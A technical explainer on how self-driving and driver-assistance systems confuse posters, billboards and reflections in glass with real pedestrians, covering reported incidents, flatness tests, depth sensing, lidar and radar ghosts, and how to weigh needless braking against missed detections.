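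The L7 case is more relevant because the picture showed a person, the sprinter Su Bingtian. Both Wu and 海峡都市报 report that the car detected the picture as a real person and made an emergency stop. Neither gives the car's speed, its distance from the billboard or an explanation from the company. Wu adds that cars from Xpeng, Nio, Aito and Tesla have been in similar accidents, but doesn't give enough detail to check the claim.

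According to the technology website EFTM (2020), a Tesla in Australia kept stopping because it treated a picture of the presenter Ben Fordham as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a bus. The account is based on a tweet and a video on the YouTube channel of David Jones, an electronics engineer. EFTM blames a "facial recognition feature", but pedestrian detection is a more likely explanation, since a car doesn't need to recognise a face to brake for a person.

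The film advertisement is John McDermid's example from the UK. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* repeats the story and adds that there were no reports of injuries. It relies on coverage in *The Telegraph*. Part of the Guessing Headlights account relies on the same coverage, by way of another newspaper, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation. The Guessing Headlights headline names Waymo, but the article acknowledges that McDermid did not. He also gave no date. The advertisement was for a film released in 2015, so the vehicle may have been an early prototype. McDermid is a government adviser, but his account is not an official finding.

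Two other Chinese stories look similar but do not involve a car braking for a picture. In 2023, a Li Auto L9 displayed pedestrians on an empty cemetery road. Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery* mentions no braking. It reports that Li Auto blamed the limits of current sensors and noted that its Max models combine lidar with cameras. CBW's *Chinese AI confuses bus ad for jaywalker* describes a system for catching jaywalkers, not part of a car, that flagged the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu because her picture was on a bus.

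Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* warns that the function may operate when it detects objects similar in shape or characteristics to vehicles and pedestrians. This general warning would cover a poster of a person, but it does not show that any Kia has braked for one.

A driver can sometimes limit the consequences of mistaken braking. Wenxuecity's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) describes a professional tester, Kang Lin, whose car braked hard for a road sign on an elevated road. Kang, who had expected the mistake and already had a foot on the accelerator, pressed it as soon as the car braked, which may have prevented a rear-end collision. A driver who did not expect the braking would probably have reacted later. In a driverless vehicle, nobody can override the braking, so it continues until the software stops detecting a person.

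## Can a vehicle tell a flat picture from a real person?

At close range, a vehicle that measures shape can usually tell a picture from a person. A body is about 0.3 metres from front to back, while a poster is flat. The difference in depth is harder to measure from farther away, and at the distance where a fast car has to start braking, it may be smaller than the measurement error.

### The flatness test, step by step

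A vehicle can measure shape without a distance sensor. Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues (2023), in *Three-dimensional reconstruction using SFM for actual pedestrian classification*, describe a flatness test that needs only one ordinary camera on a moving vehicle. It checks whether the measured points on a supposed person lie on one plane:

1. The camera takes eight images as the vehicle moves.
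2. The software finds small distinctive features, such as corners, and matches them across the images. Near features shift more than distant ones, so the software can calculate where each feature lies and where the camera was. Engineers call this structure from motion. It produces a point cloud, which is a set of points with three-dimensional coordinates.
3. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, draws a box around everything in the last image that looks like a person, including people on posters.
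4. The software projects the point cloud onto that image and keeps the points inside each box. It drops those much nearer or farther than the average, because they probably belong to something else.
5. An algorithm called RANSAC (random sample consensus) picks three of the remaining points at random, which define a plane. It then counts the inliers, the points that lie within a set tolerance of that plane. After 1,000 attempts, it keeps the plane with the most inliers.
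6. If the share of inliers is above a limit and the plane is upright, the software rejects the figure as a picture. Otherwise it accepts the figure as a real person.

The tolerance is the average spacing between neighbouring points plus a fixed amount. That amount is not in metres, because software cannot work out the true scale of a scene from one moving camera's images unless it also has the distance the camera moved.

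Structure from motion assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A walking person breaks this assumption, so the points on the body come out scattered. Scattered points do not form a plane, so the software correctly classifies the walker as real. But an actor walking across a video screen should also produce scattered points, so the software might classify the actor as real too.

The method also needs the view to change. When a car follows a bus at a steady distance, the people printed on the back of the bus look almost the same in all eight images, so there is no shift from which to calculate depth. The same is true of everything in view when the car is standing still.

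### How well did the test work?

Gomez-Donoso and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated street with three-dimensional models of people and flat boards covered in photographs. The table shows the effect of the fixed part of the tolerance when the inlier limit is 80%.

| Tolerance | Real people accepted (of 140) | Pictures parallel to the camera rejected (of 229) | Pictures at 45 degrees rejected (of 214) |
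|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 80.35% | Under 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.29% | 100% | 80.84% |
| 0.02 | 99.29% | 100% | 98.13% |
| 0.05 | 76.43% | 100% | 100% |

With the tolerance loosened from 0.02 to 0.05, the software caught the last four angled pictures but also rejected 32 more real people. It rejected even more when the inlier limit was lowered, and at a limit of 40% and a tolerance of 0.05, it accepted only 31.43% of the people.

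The settings that worked best in simulation did less well on real streets, where the reconstructions were noisier. On smartphone images that the team took from a vehicle's point of view, these settings rejected only about 76% of the depictions. The team therefore lowered the inlier limit to 50%, added the check that the plane is upright, and chose a tolerance of 0.06 after trying five values. They also tested the method with these new settings on recordings from a vehicle at the University of Sydney.

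| Images | Correct decisions | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own street images, real people | 45 of 46 | 97.83% | 89% to 99.6% |
| Own street images, depictions | 26 of 30 | 86.67% | 70% to 95% |
| Sydney, real people | 182 of 185 | 98.38% | 95% to 99.4% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples and percentages close to 100%, but they are probably too narrow. The team chose the tolerance using the same street images as the reported results, which tends to make those results look better than they should, and the 185 people in Sydney came from only about 100 reconstructions along one route. The Sydney recordings contained no depictions, so software that accepted every figure as a real person would have scored 100% on them.

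Even so, the Sydney result gives the best estimate of how often the test rejects a real person. The test did so three times in 185, or about once in 60, with an interval from about once in 20 to once in 180. Each of those errors would suppress a correct detection.

The team also replaced the plane-fitting step with PointNet++, a neural network that classifies point clouds. It rejected 98% of the depictions in the street images but accepted only 54.5% of the real people. In the Sydney recordings, it accepted only 22.22% of the real people. The comparison is weak because the network had been trained on a different collection of point clouds and the team did not retrain it on noisy street reconstructions. Still, it shows that a high rejection rate for pictures is of little use if the network also rejects many real people.

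The test's known failures matter more than its averages. It often fails on reflections in shop windows, and it can also fail when a real person stands very close to a wall. The detector's box is a rectangle, so it includes some of the wall beside the person. If most of the points lie on the wall, RANSAC finds the wall and the software rejects the person. The software could reject the man at the bus stop for this reason, because the poster behind him is a flat upright panel with many features to match. Gomez-Donoso and colleagues suggest outlining each person pixel by pixel instead of using a box, which would exclude the panel but take more computing power.

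### Judging by appearance

A vehicle can also look for visible signs that an object is fake. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Securing Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems from Split-Second Phantom Attacks*, introduced a program for this called GhostBusters. They are the team who projected a pedestrian in front of a Tesla, and they use the word "phantom" for a projected or displayed object that a vehicle takes for a real one. Their patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes four small neural networks that examine an object after a detector has found it:

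- The context network receives the surroundings with the object blanked out, and estimates whether such an object belongs there.
- The surface network receives a close crop in full colour. Bricks or leaves may show through a projected image.
- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign does not reflect light in the way that paint does.
- The depth network receives the movement of each pixel between two consecutive frames, which depends partly on distance.

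A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It uses the intermediate results of the other four, which contain more information than four yes-or-no answers.

The team filmed real traffic signs while driving through a city at night, then filmed 40 types of sign projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the networks on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the projected signs at a threshold where it labeled no real sign in the test set as fake.

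The team chose the threshold to produce that zero on those images, so it is not a measured error rate. On new images, some real signs might be classified as phantoms. Other results in the patent application suggest that the threshold is fragile. At zero errors on real signs, the context and surface networks together caught 98.6% of the phantoms, but adding the light network cut this to 66.7%. Extra information should not lower the detection rate so much. A likely explanation is that the threshold depends on whichever real sign looks most like a phantom, so one unusual image can change it a lot.

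The patent application lists pedestrians among the objects that the method covers, but all the training and test images were of signs. The results therefore don't establish how well GhostBusters would work on people, and there are reasons to expect a different outcome for each network:

- A poster at a bus stop shows a person exactly where people stand, so context would help less than it does with a stop sign projected onto a tree.
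- Print reflects daylight much as clothing does, which leaves the light network little to detect.
- The surface network would have to recognise paper or film instead of bricks and leaves.
- The depth network might do better. It caught only 15.0% of the phantoms by itself, but real signs are flat too, and real people are not.

An earlier version had only three networks, for context, surface and light. According to a press summary, it caught 97.6% of phantoms and mislabelled 2% of real objects. The 2% figure is second-hand and does not appear in the abstract of the January 2020 preprint by Nassi and colleagues. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen phantom scores as more phantom-like than a randomly chosen real object 99% of the time. A 2% error rate on real objects is compatible with that AUC. If that rate applied to pedestrians, the software would mistake one real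 person in 50 for a phantom.

More recently, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, tested whether CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text, can tell real objects from lookalikes such as toys, statues and drawings. They collected images of both and gave CLIP pairs of descriptions, one for the real object and one for the lookalike. A check like this could complement a flatness test, which would accept a statue as a real person. Street posters are harder to tell apart from real people than drawings are, though, because they usually show photographs.

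### What each sensor receives

Besides shape, posters and bodies differ in movement and temperature. The table gives typical behaviour, which varies with the weather and the equipment.

| Sensor | What it measures | On a poster | On a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo cameras | How far each feature shifts between two images taken at the same moment | Points on one plane, which continues past the printed outline | Points at different depths, with a jump to the background at the outline |
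| Lidar | The travel time of laser pulses | Points on one plane | A rounded group of points, with gaps between the limbs at close range |
| Radar | The distance, relative speed and strength of radio echoes | Little from the paper, but often a strong echo from a metal frame or the bus behind it | A fairly weak echo, with a spread of speeds when the limbs move |
| Thermal camera | The infrared radiation that surfaces give off | A panel at nearly one temperature | A warm face and hands, and cooler clothes |

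Lidar is the most direct of these. Its distance error is typically a few centimetres and grows little with range, so it can measure the depth of a body much farther away. Its main limit is the number of points. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, about 170 hit a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide at 20 metres, but only about 28 at 50 metres. Mirrors cause a different kind of lidar error, which software such as *MirrorGuard* (2026) is designed to remove.

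Radar cannot tell whether a figure is flat. At 50 metres, a radar with an angular resolution of 1 degree cannot separate two points less than about 0.9 metres apart, and a person is narrower than that. An echo from the right distance shows that something is there, but it could be the frame of a poster. Radio waves can also bounce off several surfaces and produce detections of objects that do not exist. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar*, Kraus (2020) reduced this problem in some settings.

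A thermal camera distinguishes most posters from most people on a cool evening. On a hot day, walls and panels can be as warm as skin. Sunlight can heat dark ink more than pale ink, which makes the printed figure faintly visible in the thermal image. Thick winter clothing hides much of a real person's warmth.

### Measured depth and guessed depth

Some systems estimate depth with a neural network that looks at a single image. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts this with stereo vision, which calculates distance by triangulation and requires no prior knowledge of the object. A single-image network relies on what it learned from other scenes. If a printed man looks real, the network may give him the depth of a real man, and a flatness test based on that depth would then wrongly support the false pedestrian detection.

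Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, measured this effect. They recorded 72 real scenes containing pictures, murals and screens, and compared the output of depth networks with measurements from a laser-based depth camera. One of their scores is the share of pixels where the disparity, the shift between the left and right images, is wrong by more than five pixels:

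| Method | Type | Pixels wrong by more than five |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | Single image | 30.57% |
| VGGT | Several views | 37.20% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo matching | 2.97% |
| Yao and colleagues' method | Stereo and single image combined | 3.60% |

VGGT can use several views, but Yao and colleagues found that it and a similar network relied heavily on single-image cues in these scenes. This matters for vehicles with many cameras, because their software can still estimate depth mostly from single images even when the cameras provide the views needed to measure it.

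Yao and colleagues' method uses a vision-language model to identify where stereo is unreliable, and relies more on the single-image estimate there. It did no better than ordinary stereo on pictures, but it helped on shiny and transparent surfaces, where stereo matching often fails. On a separate dataset, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than five pixels in 47.46% of transparent regions and 8.63% of the rest, so a glass cover could make the distance to a bus-stop poster much harder to measure.

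These scenes are also closer to the camera than most traffic. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, describe them as table-top and indoor wall scenes. They built their own test from 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, about 80% of them taken outdoors and 8% showing billboards or similar advertising. All the single-image networks they tried produced relief on flat surfaces. Depth Anything V2's score for false relief was about 16 times as high on the original scenes as on versions edited to remove the illusion.

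Removing the surroundings also changed the result. In one example, a network correctly predicted that a painted road was flat when given the whole scene, but predicted solid obstacles when given only the painted part. A pedestrian detector's box also crops out the surroundings, so a developer who passed only its contents to a depth network would remove the frame and wall that could have shown that the figure was a picture.

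Nguyen and colleagues reduced the error by training small additions to the network. The training rewards flat output in areas that annotators marked as illusions and keeps the output elsewhere close to the original network's. A version for vehicles would need careful testing on people who stand in front of pictures, because a network that has learned to flatten posters might also flatten the people. The dataset allows for this problem because the annotators left real objects and people out of the marked areas. About 40% of the photographs contain such objects or people on or near the illusion.

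### How far away can a vehicle measure a body's depth?

Stereo did best on pictures, but it becomes less precise with distance. Let f be the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two cameras, and Δd the smallest disparity that the software can reliably measure. As *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) sets out, the depth error at distance Z is

ΔZ = Z² × Δd / (f × B).

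A stereo pair with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, cameras 0.3 metres apart and a disparity error of 0.25 pixels has a depth error of 0.17 metres at 20 metres and 1.04 metres at 50 metres. Beyond about 27 metres, the error exceeds 0.3 metres, the thickness of a person's body from front to back.

Whether 27 metres is enough depends on the vehicle's speed. The next table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

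| Speed | Stopping distance | Depth error at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 0.03 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 0.18 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 0.90 m |

At 50 km/h, the car has about 6 metres, or 0.4 seconds, between the point where it can measure a body's depth and the point where it must brake. The two points coincide at about 58 km/h. At 80 km/h, the car must brake while the measurement error is still three times the depth of a body. A small child only 0.2 metres deep leaves even less time, because the error doesn't fall below that depth until the car is 22 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car then reaches the braking point in less than a tenth of a second.

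Loosening the tolerance does not solve this. If the measured points on a poster scatter by a metre, the tolerance must be about a metre for the software to classify the poster as flat, and it would then classify a real person as flat too. The simulated results showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

The 27-metre range is only an example. The formula gives the error for a single point, and software can reduce this by averaging many points on the same figure, although averaging helps less when neighbouring points share the same error, as they often do. Higher resolution also helps. In *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*, four times as many pixels halved the depth error, which in this example would extend the range to about 38 metres. Reaching 46 metres at the original resolution would require cameras about 0.9 metres apart. A car has room for this, but *Principles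 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a wider spacing creates more areas that only one camera can see. According to *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026), the error also grows towards the edge of the field of view, where a figure on the pavement appears once the car is close.

By contrast, the single moving camera in Gomez-Donoso and colleagues' test detects depth poorly near its line of travel, so it suits roadside posters better than people in the car's path. If it has the same focal length and travels 4 metres towards a figure 20 metres away and 3 metres to the side, 0.3 metres of depth shifts a feature by about 1.4 pixels, compared with 0.4 pixels for the stereo pair. For a feature 0.2 metres from the line of travel, such as the chest of a person directly ahead, the shift is about 0.09 pixels.

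### Clues that last longer

Software can compare a figure's distance with that of its surroundings instead of measuring the body itself. A printed figure is at the same distance as the panel around it, while a pedestrian usually stands some way in front of the background. With the same stereo cameras, the depth error reaches 1 metre at a distance of 49 metres and 3 metres at 85 metres. A car could therefore detect that someone is standing 3 metres in front of a wall from much farther away than it could measure the shape of the body. This method fails for someone leaning against the wall, who may look like part of it, and for a free-standing cardboard figure, which has no panel around it.

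The ground-contact check can also help at a distance, and it does not require assuming that the figure is 1.7 metres tall. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the distance to a pedestrian: projecting the lower edge of the detector's box onto the floor, and using a depth network calibrated with lidar. A large difference between the two estimates could reveal a poster in which the person's feet are above floor level.

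But a partly hidden person can cause the same disagreement, as the earlier examples showed. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) compares two single-camera distance estimates to find such people. Its simulated test contained 3,293 pedestrians, seen from a robot's camera 15 centimetres above the ground. Performance fell with range because the depth network could not tell distances apart beyond about 8 metres.

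Swinging legs are good evidence of a real person unless the figure is on a screen. Radar could help in that case, because a filmed actor's legs do not produce the spread of speeds that real legs do. Stillness is much weaker evidence of a picture, because real people also stand still. A man waiting at a bus stop has no gait to detect until he sets off, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in the half second that his first step takes.

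## How do reflections differ from printed figures?

A printed figure stays where its panel is, but the position of a reflection depends on where the real person stands.

### Where the mirror image appears

A flat mirror forms an image as far behind its surface as the person stands in front of it. Suppose a shop front runs parallel to the road, 5 metres to the right of a car's centre line. A person stands on the pavement, 3 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead. The person is 2 metres in front of the glass, so the image is 2 metres behind it, 7 metres to the right of the centre line and still 20 metres ahead. If w is the sideways distance to the glass and x the sideways distance to the person, then

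sideways distance to the image = 2w − x.

A woman on the opposite pavement, 5 metres to the left (x = −5), appears 15 metres to the right, deep inside the shop.

The reflected image of a standing person stays in one place as the car advances, but the patch of glass that shows it slides along the window. The patch starts 14.3 metres ahead of the car and moves 2.9 metres further along the street while the car drives 10 metres. A printed figure never moves across its panel. Reflections can also vanish suddenly because of this sliding. A window 2 metres wide shows this one for only 7 metres of driving, or 0.84 seconds at 30 km/h.

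The mirror reverses any movement towards or away from the glass. When the person walks from the shop towards the road, the image appears to move deeper into the shop. Software that tracked only the image would predict that the person was moving away from the road.

A reflected image always appears behind the glass, so a shop front beside a straight road never puts one in the car's path, but a shop front facing the car at a T-junction can. Suppose the road ends at a glass front 30 metres ahead. Someone crossing the car's lane 22 metres ahead has an image in the same lane, 38 metres ahead, and someone crossing 5 metres behind the car has one 65 metres ahead. A car that has detected the building and plans to turn has no reason to brake for either image, because both are beyond the glass. The images become a problem if the software misses the glass and takes the space behind it for open road.

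The car's own reflection starts 60 metres ahead and approaches at twice the car's speed, like an oncoming vehicle. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC* lists a patent, granted in December 2024, for recognising such self-reflections in radar data. The method checks for a second object on the line between the radar and the supposed vehicle, and uses the geometry to determine whether that object is acting as a mirror.

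### Why a flatness test accepts a reflection

Unlike a printed figure, a reflected body has depth, because light from the chest and far shoulder reaches the camera as if from different distances behind the glass. Stereo cameras and structure from motion therefore measure a body-shaped group of points behind the pane, and a flatness test classifies it as a person. This probably explains the failures on shop windows that Gomez-Donoso and colleagues reported.

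Other checks that expose posters also fail on reflections. The image is the right size for its apparent distance, and its legs swing when the person walks. If the glass reaches the pavement, the feet also touch the ground where they should. Goods displayed behind the glass can disrupt the matching of features between images, but this tends to scatter the points, and the flatness test accepts scattered points too.

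### What lidar measures at a window

Lidar does not always show whether a detected person is real. *3DRef* (Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024) reports that a laser pulse hitting a reflective surface can produce a point on the surface, a point on an object behind it, a false point from a reflection, or no point at all.

In the shop-front example, a pulse aimed at the image hits the pane after 15.1 metres. If the glass deflects it, it travels another 6.1 metres to the real person and returns the same way. The sensor calculates the position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it reports a point 21.2 metres away in the original direction, which is where the image appears to the camera. Agreement between two sensors normally makes a detection more credible, but here it adds little because the same pane caused both errors.

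A window's reflectivity depends on its coating and the angle of the light. Plain glass reflects about 4% of the light at each surface head-on, and about 18% at 71 degrees from head-on, the angle in this example. Shao, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *GRAR* that modern energy-saving coatings let visible light through but strongly reflect the near-infrared light that lidars use. A camera may therefore capture a clear view of the shop through a window where the lidar measures a mirror image.

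The share of false points caused by reflections also depends on the sensor. Zhao and Schwertfeger carried three lidars through indoor spaces with many windows and mirrors, and used a 3D model of each space to label the points. False reflected points made up between 1.7% and 9.3% of the data from one lidar, depending on the route, and between 11.6% and 29.2% from another. The shares should be lower on streets, which have fewer reflective surfaces than these interiors.

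Many lidars record several returns from one pulse. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024) explains that the last return at a window comes from the object behind the glass, because that object is farthest away. In Zhao and Schwertfeger's data, keeping only first returns to filter out reflections would leave 77% of the false reflected points and delete 38% of the points on real objects behind glass.

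In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) measured how often such false points, which they call ghosts, lead to false pedestrians. Their test set contained 102 frames from places such as building entrances and glass-walled walkways. When ordinary processing kept the three strongest returns, a standard 3D detector reported 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians. When it kept only the two strongest, the detector reported 75.8%.

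The team then trained a neural network on the full waveform, which records how the light returning from each pulse rises and falls over time. Removing the points it classified as ghosts cut the rate sharply, to 1.34%. This rate covers only ghosts, so it does not measure how many points on real people the network also removed. The method also needs raw data that commercial lidars do not normally output, so the team had to build its own system to extract them.

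For training data, Ikeda and colleagues labelled 24,412 frames from ten scenes, with the beam hitting the glass at 0 to 40 degrees from head-on. That range covers a glass front at a T-junction, but the beam from a car driving along a shopping street hits most windows at much shallower angles, such as the 71 degrees in the example.

### How radar produces ghosts

Surfaces other than glass can produce mirror images in radar. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) explains that automotive radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, and that a surface acts as a mirror if it is smooth on that scale. The dataset includes ghosts, or false detections caused by reflections, from plastered walls, parked cars, a guard rail and a concrete kerb.

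The wave can bounce off the wall on the way out, on the way back or both, so one person can produce several ghosts. *RISE* (2025), a study of indoor radar, describes how their distances and directions are related. Applied to the person in front of the shop, these relations give the following positions:

| Path of the wave | Reported direction | Reported distance | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight out and straight back | 8.5° | 20.2 m | The real person, 3.0 m to the right |
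| Out by way of the wall, straight back | 8.5° | 20.7 m | 3.1 m to the right, just behind the real person |
| Straight out, back by way of the wall | 19.3° | 20.7 m | 6.8 m to the right, inside the shop |
| Out and back by way of the wall | 19.3° | 21.2 m | 7.0 m to the right, at the mirror image |

The ghost just behind the real person is on the street side of the wall, so software that rejected only objects inside buildings would not reject it. Ghosts of this kind caused more false positives than any other kind, up to 37% of the total, in detectors that Kraus and colleagues had trained without ghost labels. All ghosts together caused roughly 40% to 60%. The team had chosen scenes with reflective surfaces, so the shares would be lower in ordinary driving.

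Labelling ghosts during training helped only partly. With all ghosts in one class, the network found them with an average precision of about 55%. Average precision is a score from 0% to 100% that combines missed objects and false reports. Labelling ghosts also lowered the score for real pedestrians and cyclists from 87% to about 80%, because the network had to separate them from very similar echoes.

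### Four ways to reject the false position

**Finding the glass.** If software can locate a pane of glass, it can mirror each point behind the pane to the street side and look for a match. Shao and colleagues do this with data from stationary survey scanners. They locate the glass by combining a colour panorama with two lidar measurements, the strength of the first return and the number of returns. They then fit a plane to the glass and fill in the parts that returned no light. A point behind the plane scores highly as a reflection if its mirrored position is close to a real point and the shapes around the two points match.

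*Mapping with Reflection* (2019) adds a test for whether a point that appears behind glass is a reflection. If a laser beam has passed through the point's mirrored position in front of the glass and hit something farther away, that position is empty, so the point must belong to a real object.

Both methods fail if the software does not find the glass, which often returns few or no lidar points. Shao and colleagues also note that real reflections are often incomplete and distorted. Lidar on a car also collects sparse data, and Ikeda and colleagues argue that this is why earlier methods based on geometry do not work on moving platforms. A polished car door is even harder to handle, because the simple mirror formula does not hold for curved surfaces.

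The image in the example is 2 metres inside the shop, so software that knows the building's outline could work out that it isn't a pedestrian on the pavement. But a real person could be standing at that spot, about to walk out of the door.

Errors in distance can also make a real person appear to be inside the building. At the T-junction, the glass is 30 metres ahead. If the software overestimates distances by 10%, it would place a person who is really 28 metres ahead at 30.8 metres, inside the building. The same error matters much less beside the road, where it would move the person on the pavement only from 3.0 to 3.3 metres to the right.

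A reflection should match a real person on the near side of the glass, with the same clothes and mirrored movements. If the camera sees both, the software can discard the reflection. This fails when the person is outside the camera's view. Software that relied on position alone would also discard a real person if two people stood in mirrored positions on either side of a café window.

*Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) shows that a tracker meant to separate echoes from real people can miss some of the people, which is more dangerous than counting an echo as an extra person. It compares tracking methods for indirect radar echoes on a recording of three pedestrians and a cyclist near a reflective wall. Three methods counted the people correctly after the initial period, but a fourth consistently counted too few after 1.5 seconds.

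A stored map can hold the outlines of buildings and the positions of large windows. Ikeda and colleagues used one to label their data. They counted a point in the area behind a reflective surface as a ghost if it was more than half a metre from anything on the map. In a moving vehicle, that rule would also label a real person behind the glass as a ghost, since maps do not contain people.

Ghosts also interfere with the vehicle's estimate of its own position. On a short test route, the average position error was 0.72 metres with the two strongest returns and 0.25 metres after ghost removal. Maps also miss temporary reflectors such as parked cars. In *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) therefore locate parked cars afresh with a camera and radar.

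### Reflections that reveal hidden people

Sometimes the reflection is the only sign of a person. In the earlier T-junction example, with the glass front 30 metres ahead, a building could hide the side street to the left as far as a corner 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. A person in that street, 22 metres ahead and 7 metres to the left, would be hidden from the car. Their image in the glass would be 38 metres ahead, and the line of sight to it would just clear the corner.

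If the person walks towards the junction at 1.4 m/s and the car approaches at 20 km/h, the car gets a direct view of the person after about 1.6 seconds. Software could use the reflection to start slowing before then, but it would lose that warning if it discarded the reflection as a false positive.

Most of the research on this idea uses radar, because many ordinary walls reflect radar waves like mirrors. In *Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a test vehicle first finds the walls with lidar. It treats a radar detection as a reflection if the detection lies behind a wall and the line from the sensor to the detection crosses that wall between its two ends. It then mirrors the detection back across the wall to find the real position.

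The team tested this on 20 recordings from four scenes. Average precision for hidden pedestrians and cyclists together was 75% when the estimated and true boxes had to overlap only slightly, and 41% when they had to overlap by half. The average position error was about 0.12 metres. On a tracking score that combines misses, false alarms and confused identities, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.58 for hidden people and 0.85 for visible ones. The method assumes that people move parallel to the wall, so it may estimate the wrong velocity for someone walking towards or away from it.

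Kim and colleagues studied pedestrians who emerge from between parked cars. Their software uses a camera image to estimate where the parked cars are, corrects the estimate with radar, and then traces the radar echoes back along their reflected paths. The table gives the results at their purpose-built test site. An estimate counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least a fifth of the total area covered by the two boxes.

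| Scene | First detection before any part of the person was visible | Correct frames | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden pedestrian | 1.4 s | 90% | 0.38 m |
| Two hidden pedestrians, one after the other | 0.5 s and 0.7 s | 89% | 0.31 m |
| One hidden pedestrian and one in view | 1.0 s | 81% | 0.58 m |

At 30 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres in 1.4 seconds, more than the 9 metres it needs to stop in the earlier braking example, so the warning could prevent a collision. But the tests used only two parked cars, and accuracy fell when a visible pedestrian produced ghosts and blocked part of the radar's view. A busy pavement would produce more ghosts and block more of the view.

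*Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar* (Cheon, Garg and Dave, 2026) reports smaller errors under easier conditions. Its radar tracked a small robot using signals reflected off a drywall panel, with an average position error of 9 centimetres. The method also worked for a walking person. The radar was fixed and most of the robot's routes fitted into an area 1.5 metres square, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work from a moving car in a street.

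Weak echoes remain a limitation. In *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface*, Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) measured the movements of a walking person by using a panel to steer radar waves into the hidden area. A city would have to install such panels at its corners. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) also relies on roadside equipment, a radar that uses ghosts to locate fully hidden vehicles in tunnels.

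### What to keep after rejecting the position

When software classifies a figure as a reflection, it should discard the figure's apparent position behind the glass but still account for the person being reflected. If it has already matched the reflection to a person it has detected directly, it doesn't need to do anything more. Otherwise, it should mirror the figure's position and direction of movement back across the glass and store the result as a possible hidden pedestrian.

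The stored position needs a generous margin. Because the formula doubles the distance to the glass, an error of half a metre in locating the pane becomes an error of one metre in locating the person. The system should also keep the record for a few seconds after the reflection disappears, since the image can slide off the edge of a window while the person keeps walking.

The software often cannot determine whether a figure that appears behind glass is a reflection or someone inside the building. It can keep both possibilities until a better view rules one out. Until then, the vehicle may have reason to slow down, because a reflection could come from a pedestrian around the corner.

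## How should needless braking be weighed against missing a real person?

Software that cannot distinguish a person from a poster of one can brake needlessly for the poster or fail to brake for the person. Any check that reduces one error tends to increase the other, so engineers have to decide how much of each to accept.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the figure is a real person whom the car will hit unless it brakes. Let N be the cost of a needless brake and M the cost of a miss, in the same unit. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × N, because the braking is wasted only if nobody is there. If it drives on, the expected cost is p × M. Braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to

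p > N / (N + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless brake, the car should brake whenever the chance that the figure is a real person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should then brake even for a figure that is 99.8% likely to be a poster. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and at 10 times it is about 9%.

How much worse a miss is than needless braking is a value judgement. The two errors also affect different people, since a miss injures a pedestrian, while needless braking mostly affects the passengers and the traffic behind.

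A detector's score cannot replace p. If a detector gives a high score to 98% of real people and 90% of life-size posters, a high score hardly changes the odds that it has detected a person rather than a poster.

The probability p also depends on what the person is about to do. The man at the bus stop is certainly real, but he will probably stay where he is. If one person in 500 at the kerb stepped out in front of the car, p would be 0.2%, and a threshold of 0.1% would require an emergency stop for everyone waiting at a kerb, which would make the car unusable. The simple rule has this result because it allows only two responses, full braking and none.

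### Why real systems may be less cautious

If a car meets ten doubtful figures a day, each with a probability p of just over 0.1% of being a real person, it would make about 3,650 emergency stops a year, only about four of them for real people. The rule would justify all of these stops, but hardly anyone would put up with ten a day. Few drivers face close to four such emergencies a year, so the true probability for an average poster must be far lower than 0.1%. Software that overestimates this probability will brake much too often.

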